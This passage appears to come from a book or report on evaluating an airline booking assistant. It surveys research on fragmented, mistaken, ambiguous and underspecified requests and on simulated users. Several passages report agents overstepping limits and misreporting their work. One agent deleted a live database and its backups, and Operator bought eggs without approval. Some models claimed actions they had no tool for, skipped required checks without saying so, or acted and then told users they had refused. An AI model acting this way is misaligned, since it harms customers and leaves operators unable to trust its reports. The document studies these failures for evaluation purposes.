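At 10,000 conversations a day, about 800 would be of a kind that does not appear in the log. The assistant won't necessarily fail on these, and the 3/n limit on the failure rate still holds if the tests are a fresh random sample. The 8% matters once developers have used the log to improve the assistant, because they have prepared it for the kinds of request in the log and one customer in twelve will bring another kind. The 400 single requests are the best available substitute for these unseen kinds, so it makes sense to hold some back for the final test.

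The estimate assumes that requests are independent draws from an unchanging population. A storm breaks both assumptions because it brings hundreds of similar requests in one afternoon, including kinds that never came up in calmer months. The assistant may also change the population if customers ask it things they never asked the old menu bot.

The estimate also depends on how finely the employee sorts the requests. With three kinds (change, cancel and refund), no kind would appear just once, and the estimate would be zero. If every different wording counted as a kind, the estimate would be close to 100%. A sensible rule is to count two requests as the same kind, however they are worded, if the specification requires the same steps for both.

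### Requests that arrive in pieces

Users can make a familiar request in an unfamiliar way. A presenter usually types the whole request at once, but a real customer might write "I need to change my flight", give the date in the next message, and mention two messages later that a child is on the same booking.

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how language models perform when a user reveals an instruction gradually. They took 600 instructions from six tasks, including writing code, querying databases and calling tools, and split each into pieces. The first piece gave the general aim and each of the others added one detail, so together they contained the same information as the original. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. For comparison, the models also received the original instruction and, separately, all the pieces at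 once as a bulleted list. The researchers tested 15 models, with ten runs of each instruction in each condition, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

Scores were 39% lower on average when the instruction arrived in pieces. With the bulleted list, models kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. On the tool-calling task, which is the closest to what a booking assistant does, GPT-4.1's score fell from 94.7% to 62.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 97.8% to 36.3%.

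Most of the loss was in reliability. For each instruction, Laban and Hayashi compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile of its scores) with its bad runs (the 10th percentile). The good runs were only 16% worse than before, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. Even with the temperature set to zero, the gap was around 30 points.

The researchers trace the failures mainly to models that answer too early. A model fills in the missing details with assumptions, proposes a full solution, and then relies on it even when later messages conflict with it. Longer replies made this worse, since they contained more assumptions. Splitting an instruction into just two pieces was enough to cause the problem.

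Repeating the information helped somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0% with the original instruction and 59.1% when it came in pieces. The score rose to 65.3% when every message repeated everything the user had said so far, and to 76.6% when a final message repeated it all. Laban and Hayashi consider the final message unrealistic, because a system can't know in advance which message will be the last. But the airline's policy requires the booking assistant to list the details before any state-changing action, and the harness could repeat all the customer's messages at that point. This might recover part of the loss, although the experiment didn't test flight booking.

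The 39% figure does not predict how a current booking assistant would perform. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and they were not told that details would follow. τ-bench's simulated customers also take several messages to explain themselves, and GPT-5.5 still succeeded in 79.5% of the benchmark's airline runs. However, the experiment behind the 39% was easier than real life in one respect, because its simulated users always supplied every detail eventually and never took anything back.

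Real customers correct themselves. If someone writes "Friday" and later "sorry, I meant Thursday", both days stay in the context, and the model has to work out that Thursday replaces Friday. If the assistant has already listed six Friday flights, the context contains far more text about the wrong day than the right one. Models rely too much on their own earlier answers, so late corrections probably cause more trouble than early ones. Laban and Hayashi's experiment included no corrections, so this is an inference from their results.

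### Customers who are mistaken

Some customers make a clear request based on a false belief. Mia might write "you cancelled my flight, so please refund me" when the airline has only moved it by twenty minutes. The assistant should check the booking and correct her before it does anything else.

In *DRIFT-BENCH*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how models cope with flawed instructions, including ones with a false premise. They used 200 tasks on databases and operating systems and 150 tasks with online services. To make sure the tasks were possible, they kept only those that at least two of three models had solved with correct instructions. Language models then rewrote the instructions to insert the flaws. Seven models attempted the tasks with the original instructions, with the flawed ones, and with the flawed ones again when allowed to ask a simulated user questions.

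When the models could not ask questions, false premises cut their success rate by an average of 41% on the database and operating-system tasks and 34% on the online services. Some of this loss was unavoidable, because the researchers scored the flawed tasks against the original goal, which a model sometimes cannot discover without asking.

Letting the models ask questions had mixed effects. On the database and operating-system tasks, six of the seven models gained between 5 and 17 points. (The paper gives two conflicting sets of figures for the seventh, GPT-5.2.) On the online services, four models changed by four points or less, but Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 40% to 2%, Llama 4 from 54% to 4%, and Qwen3 from 46% to 18%. Bao and colleagues call this a "Clarification Paradox" and explain it partly by the fact that some models stopped producing correctly formatted tool calls once they could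 also hold a conversation. An operator would notice this fault on the first day of testing and could probably fix it in the harness, so these results are weak evidence against letting an assistant ask questions.

Their safety results are more worrying, but easy to misread. On the database and operating-system tasks, they counted a run as safe if the model either never used a high-risk tool or asked a useful question before using one. Only about 29% of runs with false premises met this definition. But a model that used such a tool correctly after looking up the facts itself would also count as unsafe. In Mia's case, reading the booking is better than asking her about it, because she is the one who is mistaken. So in the other 71% of runs, models used a high-risk tool without first asking a useful question, but they did not necessarily do harm.

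### Requests the tools cannot satisfy

Customers also ask the assistant to do things it has no tools for. They can't see which tools it has, and if it handles refunds well, they have no reason to think it can't arrange a wheelchair.

*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests models in the role of a simulated voice assistant for cars, with 58 tools and 19 rules. In 90 of the tasks, the request is impossible because something the assistant needs has been removed: a whole tool, one setting of a tool, or part of a result. For example, a route search might return "unknown" instead of a list of routes. To pass, the model must tell the user what it cannot do, and must not break any rules in the process.

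GPT-5 was the most dependable model on the impossible tasks. It passed 74% of its runs, but it passed all three runs on only 60% of the tasks (its pass^3). Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower pass^3 on these tasks, at 48%, but a higher one on ordinary tasks, at 80% compared with GPT-5's 66%. An operator therefore can't assume that the model that completes the most ordinary tasks for customers will also be the most honest about what it can't do.

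In about 40% of the GPT-4.1 failures examined, the model invented something, such as reporting an action for which it had no tool. GPT-5 did this less. In about 70% of its failures, it did not say that it had been unable to do part of the job. For example, the rules require a weather check before the assistant opens the sunroof. If the weather tool is missing, the model might open the sunroof anyway and not mention the check. Somebody watching would see the sunroof open as requested and have no reason to suspect a problem. An airline's assistant could fail in the same way if the insurance lookup returned nothing and it issued the refund without saying so.

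Errors in the test caused some of the failures. The simulated user is given the information about what is missing and judges whether the model acknowledged it, but this judgement can be wrong. Kirmayr and colleagues inspected every failure in five rounds of GPT-5 runs and found 22 errors by the simulated user in 450 runs of the impossible tasks. For eight of the 90 tasks, these errors were the only reason GPT-5 did not have a perfect record.

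### Customers who act for themselves

In τ-bench, only the assistant can change anything. Real customers can use the airline's app to change their seat, cancel a flight or pay for a bag during the conversation.

In the phone-support test in τ²-bench, Barres and colleagues gave the simulated customer 30 tools for operating a phone. Half read the phone's state and half change it. The assistant has 13 tools for the phone company's records and cannot see the phone. To fix a broken data connection, it may have to enable roaming in the company's system, ask the customer to read out the status bar, and then talk the customer through turning off airplane mode. The task counts as solved if the connection works at the end.

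Models from early 2025 failed more than half of the tasks. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 34%, o4-mini on 42% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 49%. To measure how much of the difficulty came from working through a customer, the researchers also gave the assistant control of all the tools, and success rates rose by roughly 20 percentage points. The faults and their fixes were the same, so the difference came from having to guide another person. These models are now old, and the gap may be smaller for newer ones.

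The simulated customer in this test touches the phone only when the assistant asks. This makes it more reliable than the one in τ-bench's online shop, with an error rate of 16% instead of 40%, but the test leaves out customers who act on their own initiative. Suppose the assistant reads Mia's booking and offers her three new flights, and she gets impatient and cancels the booking in the app. The lookup result in the model's context still shows a valid ticket, and the model receives no information about the cancellation unless the harness reads the booking again.

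### Whether simulated customers resemble real ones

All four experiments used a language model to play the user. If simulated users don't behave enough like people, the scores may be wrong, and the operator may try to fix the wrong things. Two research groups checked this in 2026 by having people play the customer in τ-bench.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customer in all 165 airline and shop tasks, about three people per task. They then ran the same tasks with 31 models as the customer. GPT-5.2 was the assistant throughout. The table compares people's messages with those of GPT-4o, one of the simulated customers.

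| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give more details at once than people did. A person would ask for help with a return and give a first name, while a simulated customer might give a full name, an email address, an order number and a date. When something went wrong, simulated customers politely tried something else instead of complaining as people did.

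This made the assistant's job easier. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose models used to simulate customers led to higher success rates than people did. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or characters led to lower rates, but Zhou and colleagues think this is because those models follow complicated instructions badly, not because they are more realistic.

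*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with GPT-4o as the assistant and participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. To measure difficulty, the researchers ran every shop task five times with a simulated customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three at each possible success rate (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%), so the simulated average was 50%. With American participants the average was 45.2%, a small overall difference.

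The results for individual levels were much further apart. On the tasks where the assistant had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans. On those where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with only 39.0%. Chance explains part of the difference on the hardest tasks, because the assistant may fail a task five times out of five even if its true success rate is 20% or 30%. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the difference in the middle of the scale. An operator that used simulated customers to decide which requests to send to an employee could easily pick the wrong ones.

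Success rates also differed between groups of people. The assistant succeeded with 50.6% of the tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 participants. The gap between the dialects remained after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Differences between the countries were not statistically significant. In *CAR-bench*, by contrast, the age, conversational style and technical skill of simulated users made no significant difference to the results. Simulated users may vary much less than the people they represent, so a test like that does not show that an assistant serves everyone equally well.

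The causes of failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The assistant alone was at fault in 49% of the simulated failures and 24% of the human ones, while the customer alone was at fault in 40% and 62%. People misunderstood things, left things out or did only part of what the task asked. Some of these mistakes may come from the experiment, because a participant acting out a stranger's shopping problem has less reason to be careful than someone who wants their own money back. But a developer who works only from simulated failures will spend most of their time fixing the assistant's mistakes and too little making it detect the customer's.

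The two groups relied on the same automatic scoring, which has its own problems. Zhou and colleagues asked the participants whether the assistant had done the job. The participants said yes in 70.6% of the conversations that the scoring program had marked as failures, and judged 33% of those it had passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. These disagreements don't show which judgment was right, because a customer may be happy with a refund that breaks the rules or see a correct refusal as a failure. Some of the tasks were also faulty. *τ²-Bench* reuses the airline and shop tasks, and a later release of its software contains more than 75 fixes to them, according to *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training models.

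Telling a model to act more like a person can make it resemble people less overall. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, using a prompt based on their findings. Some of its habits moved closer to those of real people, but its overall resemblance fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point scale, and its success rates became less predictive of human success rates.

They recommend using simulated customers for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to check whether the same assistant still performs best. An airline could do this before release with volunteers, or with a small share of its real customers while employees watch. A study the size of theirs, with fewer than 500 human conversations, would still be too small to show that serious mistakes are rare.

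## Requests that are ambiguous or incomplete

Lena has two bookings with the airline. One takes her to Boston this Thursday, the other to Denver next Tuesday, and both include a return flight. On Monday she writes, "move my flight to Friday".

An ambiguous request has two or more reasonable interpretations. Lena could mean any of four flights, and for the Denver trip it's also unclear which Friday she means. Her request is also incomplete, meaning it omits information needed to carry it out as intended. Even if an assistant knew which flight she meant, it wouldn't know which of Friday's departures she wants or how much extra she would pay.

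The airline's records can settle some of this, but they can also mislead. Suppose the Denver ticket is basic economy, which the assistant isn't allowed to change. That is only weak evidence that Lena means Boston, because customers often don't know the fare rules. If she does mean Denver, the assistant should tell her that it can't change that ticket.

If a customer with several bookings doesn't say which flight they mean, an employee would ask "Do you mean Thursday's flight to Boston?" and have the answer in seconds. This problem will probably never come up in a demo, because a presenter's test account tends to contain only one booking.

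### Six kinds of gap

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, divide the information an agent needs into three parts. The goal is the intended result and what counts as finished. The context is the people, records and other inputs needed to produce it. The constraints are what the agent may do or look at, what needs approval, and what has to stay unchanged. Any of these can be ambiguous or missing, which gives six kinds of gap. Here is how each could look to the booking assistant:

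| | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "I can't fly to Boston on Thursday, please sort it out." (Change or cancel?) | "I have a flight to Boston on Thursday." (She doesn't say what she wants.) |
| Context | "Move my flight to Friday." (Which booking?) | "Move a flight to Friday." (She isn't logged in and gives no name or booking number.) |
| Constraints | "Move my Boston flight to Friday, but don't let it get expensive." (Is $60 too much?) | "Move my Boston flight to Friday." (She won't pay more than $50 extra but doesn't mention it.) |

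Real requests often have several gaps at once, and some gaps are hard to classify. For example, the choice among Friday's departures could be part of the goal or part of the context.

The missing constraint differs from the other five because the request looks complete. If Lena leaves out what she wants or who she is, the assistant can detect that something is missing. Her last message contains no sign of a $50 limit, so the limit will come up only if the assistant tells her the price before making the change.

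### What each gap does to an agent

Huang and colleagues measured these effects on agents that work with files and software. Their 48 tasks, adapted from two existing benchmarks, include writing a sales report, scheduling a meeting and setting folder permissions. Each task has a full version and six others, each mainly weakening one part of the information. The agent gets the tools it needs, along with some that lead to the wrong source and some that open protected material.

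The researchers ran five models (two from DeepSeek, two from OpenAI, and GLM-5.3) in each of four harnesses and repeated every version three times, for a total of 48 × 7 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 20,160 runs, or 2,880 for each of the seven conditions. Completion includes taking the required steps as well as producing the result, and success requires both completion and compliance. The scoring program checked every run against the constraints of the full version, including any the agent never received.

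| Condition | Completion | Compliance | Success | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
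| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

When the goal or context was unclear, agents usually failed to finish the task but broke few rules. Unclear context also led agents to process the most text of any gap, about 62% more than with full information, probably because they searched through several possible sources.

When the constraints were missing, agents finished slightly more often than with full information, but every finished run broke a rule. An audience would have seen a finished report or a scheduled meeting in more than three-quarters of the runs with missing constraints.

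It's hard to blame an agent for breaking a rule that nobody told it. In the example that Huang and colleagues publish, the full version of the meeting task forbids opening a "validation packet", and the tool's description includes a warning that the packet contains protected credentials. The version with missing constraints omits both warnings and includes the instruction to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that opens the packet is following its instructions, so the zero in the table is not a sign of disobedience.

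It does show how much the agents' compliance depended on having the rule in writing. That matters to an operator even if the agent is blameless, because a customer who pays $90 more than she wanted has still lost the money. The result for ambiguous constraints reflects somewhat worse on the agents. The ambiguous version of the same meeting task still prohibits retrieving clearly secret material, but it describes the packet as something used to complete the submission. The prohibition gave a careful agent reason to hesitate, though the description also gave an agent an excuse for opening the packet.

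The other reason for caution is that nobody answered the agents' questions. If an agent asked what to do and waited, the run normally counted as incomplete. This distorts the results most when the goal is missing. One such request names a file and lists what the agent must leave alone, but contains no task. The only sensible response is a question, yet when the goal was missing, 95% of the runs in which the agent asked one counted as failures.

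Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers to the agents' questions would have raised success rates. For each run in which an agent asked a question, they substituted the average result of the same model and harness on the full version of the task. Success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% with a missing goal, and from 25.0% to 31.6% with an ambiguous one. After this adjustment, agents did worse with an ambiguous goal than with a missing one because they noticed the problem less often. With missing constraints, success rose only from zero to 3.2% because agents hardly ever asked. These estimates are optimistic, since they assume complete answers and ignore any rule an agent broke before it asked.

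An operator can't use a model's handling of clear requests to predict how it will handle requests with gaps. OpenAI's two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, had the highest success rates with full information and the lowest across the six kinds of gap. The harness also affected how models responded to gaps. When information was incomplete or ambiguous, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked a question in 47% of its runs in one harness and 3% in another.

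### Acting on the wrong thing

If an assistant leaves a task unfinished, the customer is annoyed but can try again. Moving the wrong booking is usually worse. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of mistake in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, using a benchmark called UnderSpecBench. They gave coding agents 69 routine maintenance jobs, such as deleting an old branch of a project's code or restarting a service.

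Each job had 32 versions, for a total of 2,208 instructions. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they named the target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained system or a shared one where nobody could undo it. The correct action was the same in every version of a job. Five combinations of model and harness attempted the jobs, with all confirmation prompts switched off.

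Ji and colleagues recorded two kinds of overstep. A wrong-target action changes something other than the intended object, such as when the booking assistant moves Lena's Denver flight instead of her Boston one. An out-of-scope action does more than the job requires, such as when the assistant moves both of her Boston flights but she wanted to move only the first.

A vague target made agents slightly less likely to act but far more likely to act on the wrong object. When the instruction gave the target's full name, agents acted in 70.9% of runs, and 9.6% of those actions hit the wrong target. When it used a phrase that fitted several objects, such as "the old one", agents acted in 59.5% of runs, and 75.1% of those actions hit the wrong target. Across all runs, including those where agents didn't act, they hit the wrong target about 45% of the time with the vaguest targets and 7% with the clearest.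 Vague wording about the action itself did less harm, because agents that knew the target could often work out what to do.

The abstract overstates the overall result. It reports at least one overstep in 55.8–67.8% of runs, depending on the combination, but this range covers only the runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the range was 27.0–46.3%. Most of the models were also small and cheap, and a company that keeps its confirmation prompts on would catch some of these mistakes.

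Mistakes like this also happen outside the laboratory. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident at PocketOS, which supplies software that car-rental businesses rely on. An agent was reportedly working on a task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The instruction did not confine the agent to that copy, and the agent deleted the live database and its backups.

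Models can fill smaller gaps in the same way. *Learning to Ask* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on unclear requests and, according to *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found that agents make up missing arguments (the values a tool call needs) instead of asking for them. If the airline's tool for changing a booking requires a flight number and Lena hasn't chosen a flight, the model may supply one. The harness can check that the number has the right form and that the flight exists, but it can't tell from the call alone whether Lena or the model chose the flight.

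### Why models guess

Training is probably part of the explanation. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* that developers train language models mainly to answer questions, with little guidance on when to ask one. Ji and colleagues think rewards for completing tasks add to the problem, but they didn't test this.

Such rewards could teach a model to guess instead of asking. Suppose a model earns 1 point for completing a training task and 0 for anything else, and nobody answers its questions. If its best guess is right 30% of the time, it averages 0.3 points by guessing and 0 by asking. Any guess with some chance of success scores higher on average than asking, and refunding the wrong customer scores the same 0 as leaving the task unfinished. The incentive to guess is weaker if a simulated customer answers questions, as in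 τ-bench, so its strength depends a lot on how developers build the training environment. Choosing a model by its success rate in AM-Bench also favors guessing, because that score gives no credit for asking a question.

The context can also make one reading look more certain than it is. Lena's phrase "my flight" already suggests that there is only one. Suppose the model reads the Boston booking first and then searches for Friday flights to Boston. The context now contains a Boston booking and six Boston flights, while the Denver trip appears only as a booking number in her profile. Nearly all of this text fits the Boston reading, but Lena has said nothing new, and the extra Boston text is there only because the model guessed Boston.

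This account is an inference, but it fits what researchers have observed. Ji and colleagues found from their logs that agents picked a plausible object from whatever was nearby and acted on it. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of long tasks with missing details, found that a vague phrase such as "the file" can mislead an agent more than leaving out the detail. The phrase seems to refer to something definite, so the agent makes a confident assumption, whereas an omission is easier to notice.

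An agent may also have to guess how far to go. In February 2025 the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler described asking Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, to find cheap eggs for delivery. It ordered a dozen, for a total of about $31, without asking him to approve the purchase. A request to find something doesn't authorize an agent to buy it, and OpenAI had said that Operator would ask for approval before submitting an order.

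### When a question is worth its cost

An assistant that asked about everything would be as tiresome as the old menu bot. According to Pu and colleagues, each question interrupts the user and delays the work, and too many questions reduce trust. They argue that an agent should ask when the value of the information outweighs these drawbacks, but they leave the formal rule to future work.

A simple version is easy to derive. Let p be the probability that the assistant's best reading of the request is right, L the loss if it acts on a wrong reading, and c the cost of a question. If it acts at once, its expected loss is (1 − p) × L. If it asks and gets a clear answer, it pays c and then does the right thing. So it should ask if

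(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose the assistant is 70% sure that Lena means the Boston flight. Asking her would take time and patience worth $2, while moving the wrong flight would cost $200 to fix. The expected loss from acting is 0.3 × $200 = $60, 30 times the cost of asking, so the assistant should ask. If it only needs to search for Friday flights, searching for the wrong city wastes perhaps $1. The expected loss is then 30 cents, less than the cost of asking, so it should search.

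The rule also gives the confidence needed to act without asking, which is 1 − c/L. For the $200 change, this is 99%. For the $1 search, a $2 question isn't worth asking at any level of confidence.

If the two readings lead to the same action, L is zero and there's no need to ask. For example, if Lena writes "is my flight on time?", the assistant can report on both trips. The assistant should normally try quick lookups before asking a question, since they may raise p with little effort. If Lena's answer resolves the doubt only half the time, the expected benefit of asking about the $200 change falls from $60 to $30, which is still well above $2.

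The rule's biggest weakness is that the assistant has to estimate p. If a model puts its confidence at 99.5% when 70% would be accurate, it will calculate an expected loss of $1 and go ahead. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models' stated confidence was a poor guide to which airline runs had succeeded, so this could easily happen. An operator can avoid relying on p by requiring the assistant to ask before any expensive action if the customer has more than one booking.

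The rule fails for a different reason when a constraint is missing, because the assistant sees no competing reading and p seems close to 1. The confirmation that the airline's policy already requires before any state-changing action helps here. The customer has to answer it anyway, so settling a doubt at that point takes almost no extra effort, provided that the message includes the right details. Lena would say yes to "Shall I move your flight to Friday?" whichever flight she meant. "Shall I move Thursday's flight to Boston to 9:10 on Friday, for $70 more?" lets her notice both a wrong booking and a price above her limit.

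### How well models choose between acting and asking

Liu and colleagues tested this choice with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. In one version of each pair, the agent had everything it needed to go ahead. In the other, the researchers changed one thing so that the agent should refuse or ask a question. A model scored on a pair only if it got both versions right, so a model that always acts or always refuses would score zero.

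The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1% of those they shouldn't have. Newer models may do better, but some model families got better at acting and worse at holding back from one generation to the next.

The 17 models got an average of 51% of pairs right when the instruction lacked a value that the task needed, and 39% when the instruction fitted more than one action. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score for missing values, 69%, but got 33% of the ambiguous pairs right. There were only 30 to 39 pairs of each kind, and each model attempted them once, so the individual scores are rough. The averages still match AM-Bench's finding that agents notice missing information more readily than ambiguity.

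Seven models that were asked to cancel a flight and rebook cancelled it before they detected that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where agents should not have acted, the agent carried out the action and then reported to the user that it had refused. A customer who received that message would have no reason to check the booking.

The size of the possible loss, L in the rule, also has little effect on how models behave. Liu and colleagues found that models held back correctly on 58.5% of the tasks that would change something and 61.8% of those that only called for a report. In UnderSpecBench, agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction concerned a contained system and 64.0% when it concerned a shared one. Ji and colleagues suggest that a vague target gives the agent something specific to ask about, while a dangerous action signals a risk without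 pointing to any missing fact. That would explain why agents asked more often as the target became vaguer but hardly changed their behavior as the stakes rose.

Models can adjust how many questions they ask to how willing the user is to be interrupted, at least when the operator spells this out. Pu and colleagues did 300 runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with instructions describing different users. When the instructions described a user who was waiting to answer and told the model not to guess, it asked 266 questions. When they described a busy executive and told it to interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, it asked 124. It still kept about two-thirds of the benefit of asking, raising its score for partial progress by 16.7 points instead of 25.6, so it seems to have dropped mainly the less useful questions.

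### Asking too little and too much

To measure how much asking questions helps, Pu and colleagues deleted one or two details from tasks that models could already do. They gave the models a tool for questioning a simulated user, who knew the original instruction and answered only questions about the deleted details. One set contained 100 tasks involving various software tools. The table shows how many of these the models solved in at least one of three attempts.

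| | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Details deleted, no questions | 47% | 42% | 39% |
| Details deleted, questions allowed | 78% | 74% | 71% |
| Runs with a question | 73% | 97% | 73% |

The scores in the first row are perfect because the researchers kept only tasks that Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and one other model had solved. Counting the best of three attempts also inflates every model's score. Even so, the gains from asking are large, and none of the three models fully recovered its original score.

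GPT-5.2 gained one point more than Opus 4.5 by asking questions in nearly every run. In 20 of the 100 tasks, agents could work out the missing detail, so many of its questions were probably unnecessary. A language model that reviewed the conversations found excessive questioning in 38% of the GPT-5.2 runs that contained questions, compared with 15% for Opus 4.5. On a set of programming tasks, however, frequent questions helped. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its runs and its score rose from 69% to 91%, while Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and its score stayed at 79%. An operator therefore can't rely on one rate of questions for every product.

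### Training a model to ask

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) tried to teach a small model when to ask a clarifying question and what to ask. Their main test uses questions about financial tables, and about 16% of the questions are ambiguous. For example, a question about a company's losses might not specify which of two years it refers to.

Their training method, CIGAsk, adds two rewards to the usual one for a correct answer. One depends on whether the model asked at all. The model gains 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous question and loses 0.3 for failing to. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear question, and gets nothing either way for answering a clear question directly. The other reward measures how useful the user's reply was:

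information gain = log P(correct answer, given the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply)

If the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 80%, the gain is log 4, or about 1.4. If the reply doesn't change the probability, the gain is zero. The researchers calculate these probabilities with a frozen copy of the model, so the measure doesn't drift as training changes the model.

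The trained model scored 0.795 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how closely its answers match the correct ones. Without training, the same model scored 0.312 when it always answered directly and 0.177 when a prompt made it ask about every question. Li and colleagues also trained a version only on example conversations that included questions. It scored 0.581 but never asked anything. The model did not learn to ask until it was rewarded for asking, which supports the view that models guess partly because of what their training rewards.

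CIGAsk still asks too often for some purposes. The trained model asked about 87.3% of the ambiguous questions and 26.0% of the clear ones. If an airline's booking assistant had the same rates and 16% of its 10,000 daily requests were ambiguous, it would ask about 1,400 useful questions and 2,180 needless ones. At $2 each, all these questions would cost about $7,160 a day. If every request was for a change where a mistake costs $200 and the best guess is right 70% of the time, the useful questions would save about $84,000 a day, far more than the total cost of asking. If every request was instead for a search where a mistake costs $1, they would save only about $420, and the airline would lose money by asking.

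The evidence is weaker for agents that use tools. Deng and colleagues trained a separate small model, a clarifier, to join τ-bench conversations in which the customer's first instruction is vague. After each tool call, the clarifier decides whether to ask the customer a question. Its reward is also an information gain, but it measures how much the answer raises the probability of the customer's true goal. The simulated customer used in training reveals details only in response to specific questions, to keep the clarifier from earning rewards with generic ones.

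The researchers trained the clarifier on shop conversations and then tested it on the airline tasks as well. The agent's airline success rate was 14.3% without a clarifier, 13.3% with an untrained one and 17.3% with the trained one. The trained clarifier's improvement over no clarifier amounts to four or five extra successes in 150 runs, which could be chance. Training clearly cut the average number of questions per conversation, from 4.2 to 1.3 over the shop and airline tasks together. Across five agent models, Deng and colleagues report an average gain of 3.7%, with 0.3 extra steps per conversation.

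The clarifier also asks its question after a tool call has returned. This works well if the assistant has just searched for flights or read a booking, but it is too late if the assistant has just cancelled a booking. An airline would need the clarifier to run before every state-changing action, which Deng and colleagues did not test.

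## Company rules that are ambiguous or incomplete

The assistant can ask Lena what she means when her request is unclear, but she can't clarify the airline's own rule, because only the airline can decide what it wants to allow. The assistant usually can't consult the airline during a conversation, so it acts on some interpretation of the unclear rule. A tester then has to judge whether that interpretation was "as specified".

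### Four things that "as specified" can mean

"As specified" can refer to what the operator intended, how it worded the policy, what the prompt and tool descriptions convey to the model, or which answers a test scores as correct. The airline's 24-hour cancellation rule shows how these can differ.

The airline's policy allows the assistant to cancel any booking within 24 hours of purchase. The airline intends this for customers who book by mistake or change their minds overnight, but a reseller could also book fifty seats every evening and cancel the unsold ones the next afternoon. The assistant would be following the policy, although nobody at the airline wanted this.

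The prompt and tool descriptions can then differ from the policy. For example, a developer might describe the cancellation tool as "for bookings made today or yesterday". A ticket bought at 9:00 yesterday is 30 hours old at 15:00 today, so it fits the tool description but not the policy. The tool's code may not enforce either rule.

Finally, someone has to write the expected result of each test. If that person checks only the time of purchase, the answer key may list cancellation as the correct result for a half-flown trip like Omar's, and an assistant that correctly refuses will then fail the test.

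### How a rule can be unclear

*DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of unclear return rules, classifies ambiguities based on earlier research into legal and software requirements. The table applies the main types to invented refund rules.

| Type | What makes the rule unclear | Example | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | A term has borderline cases | "Refund customers who cancel because of serious illness." | Is a migraine serious? |
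| Semantic ambiguity | The words and grammar are clear, but the sentence has several meanings | "Refunds are available within 24 hours." | Is that the deadline for asking or for paying? |
| Referential ambiguity | A word could refer to more than one thing | "If a customer cancels a companion's ticket, refund their fare." | Whose fare? |
| Coordination ambiguity | "And", "or" or a list can group the words in several ways | "Refund customers who cancel for illness or bereavement with written proof." | Does illness need proof? |
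| Incompleteness | The rule lacks information needed to apply it | "Refunds go to the original payment method." | What if the customer has closed that account? |

Borkakoty and colleagues also count a missing condition as a separate type. For example, Amazon tells customers not to put items from different orders in the same return, but the rule gives no consequence for doing so.

An editor can quickly fix some of these rules, since the airline presumably knows whose fare it meant. The closed account and migraine cases are harder to fix, because the airline may never have decided what it wants in them.

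### What models do with unclear rules

To build their benchmark, Borkakoty and colleagues had GPT-4.1 look for ambiguities in Amazon's public return policy, and two experts checked what it found. Another model wrote 500 return requests that depended on these ambiguities, and the researchers narrowed them to 40. In one, Amazon has already warned a customer about returning too many items. The customer now wants to return headphones after two hours of testing, a wall adapter after one use, and an unopened laptop cover.

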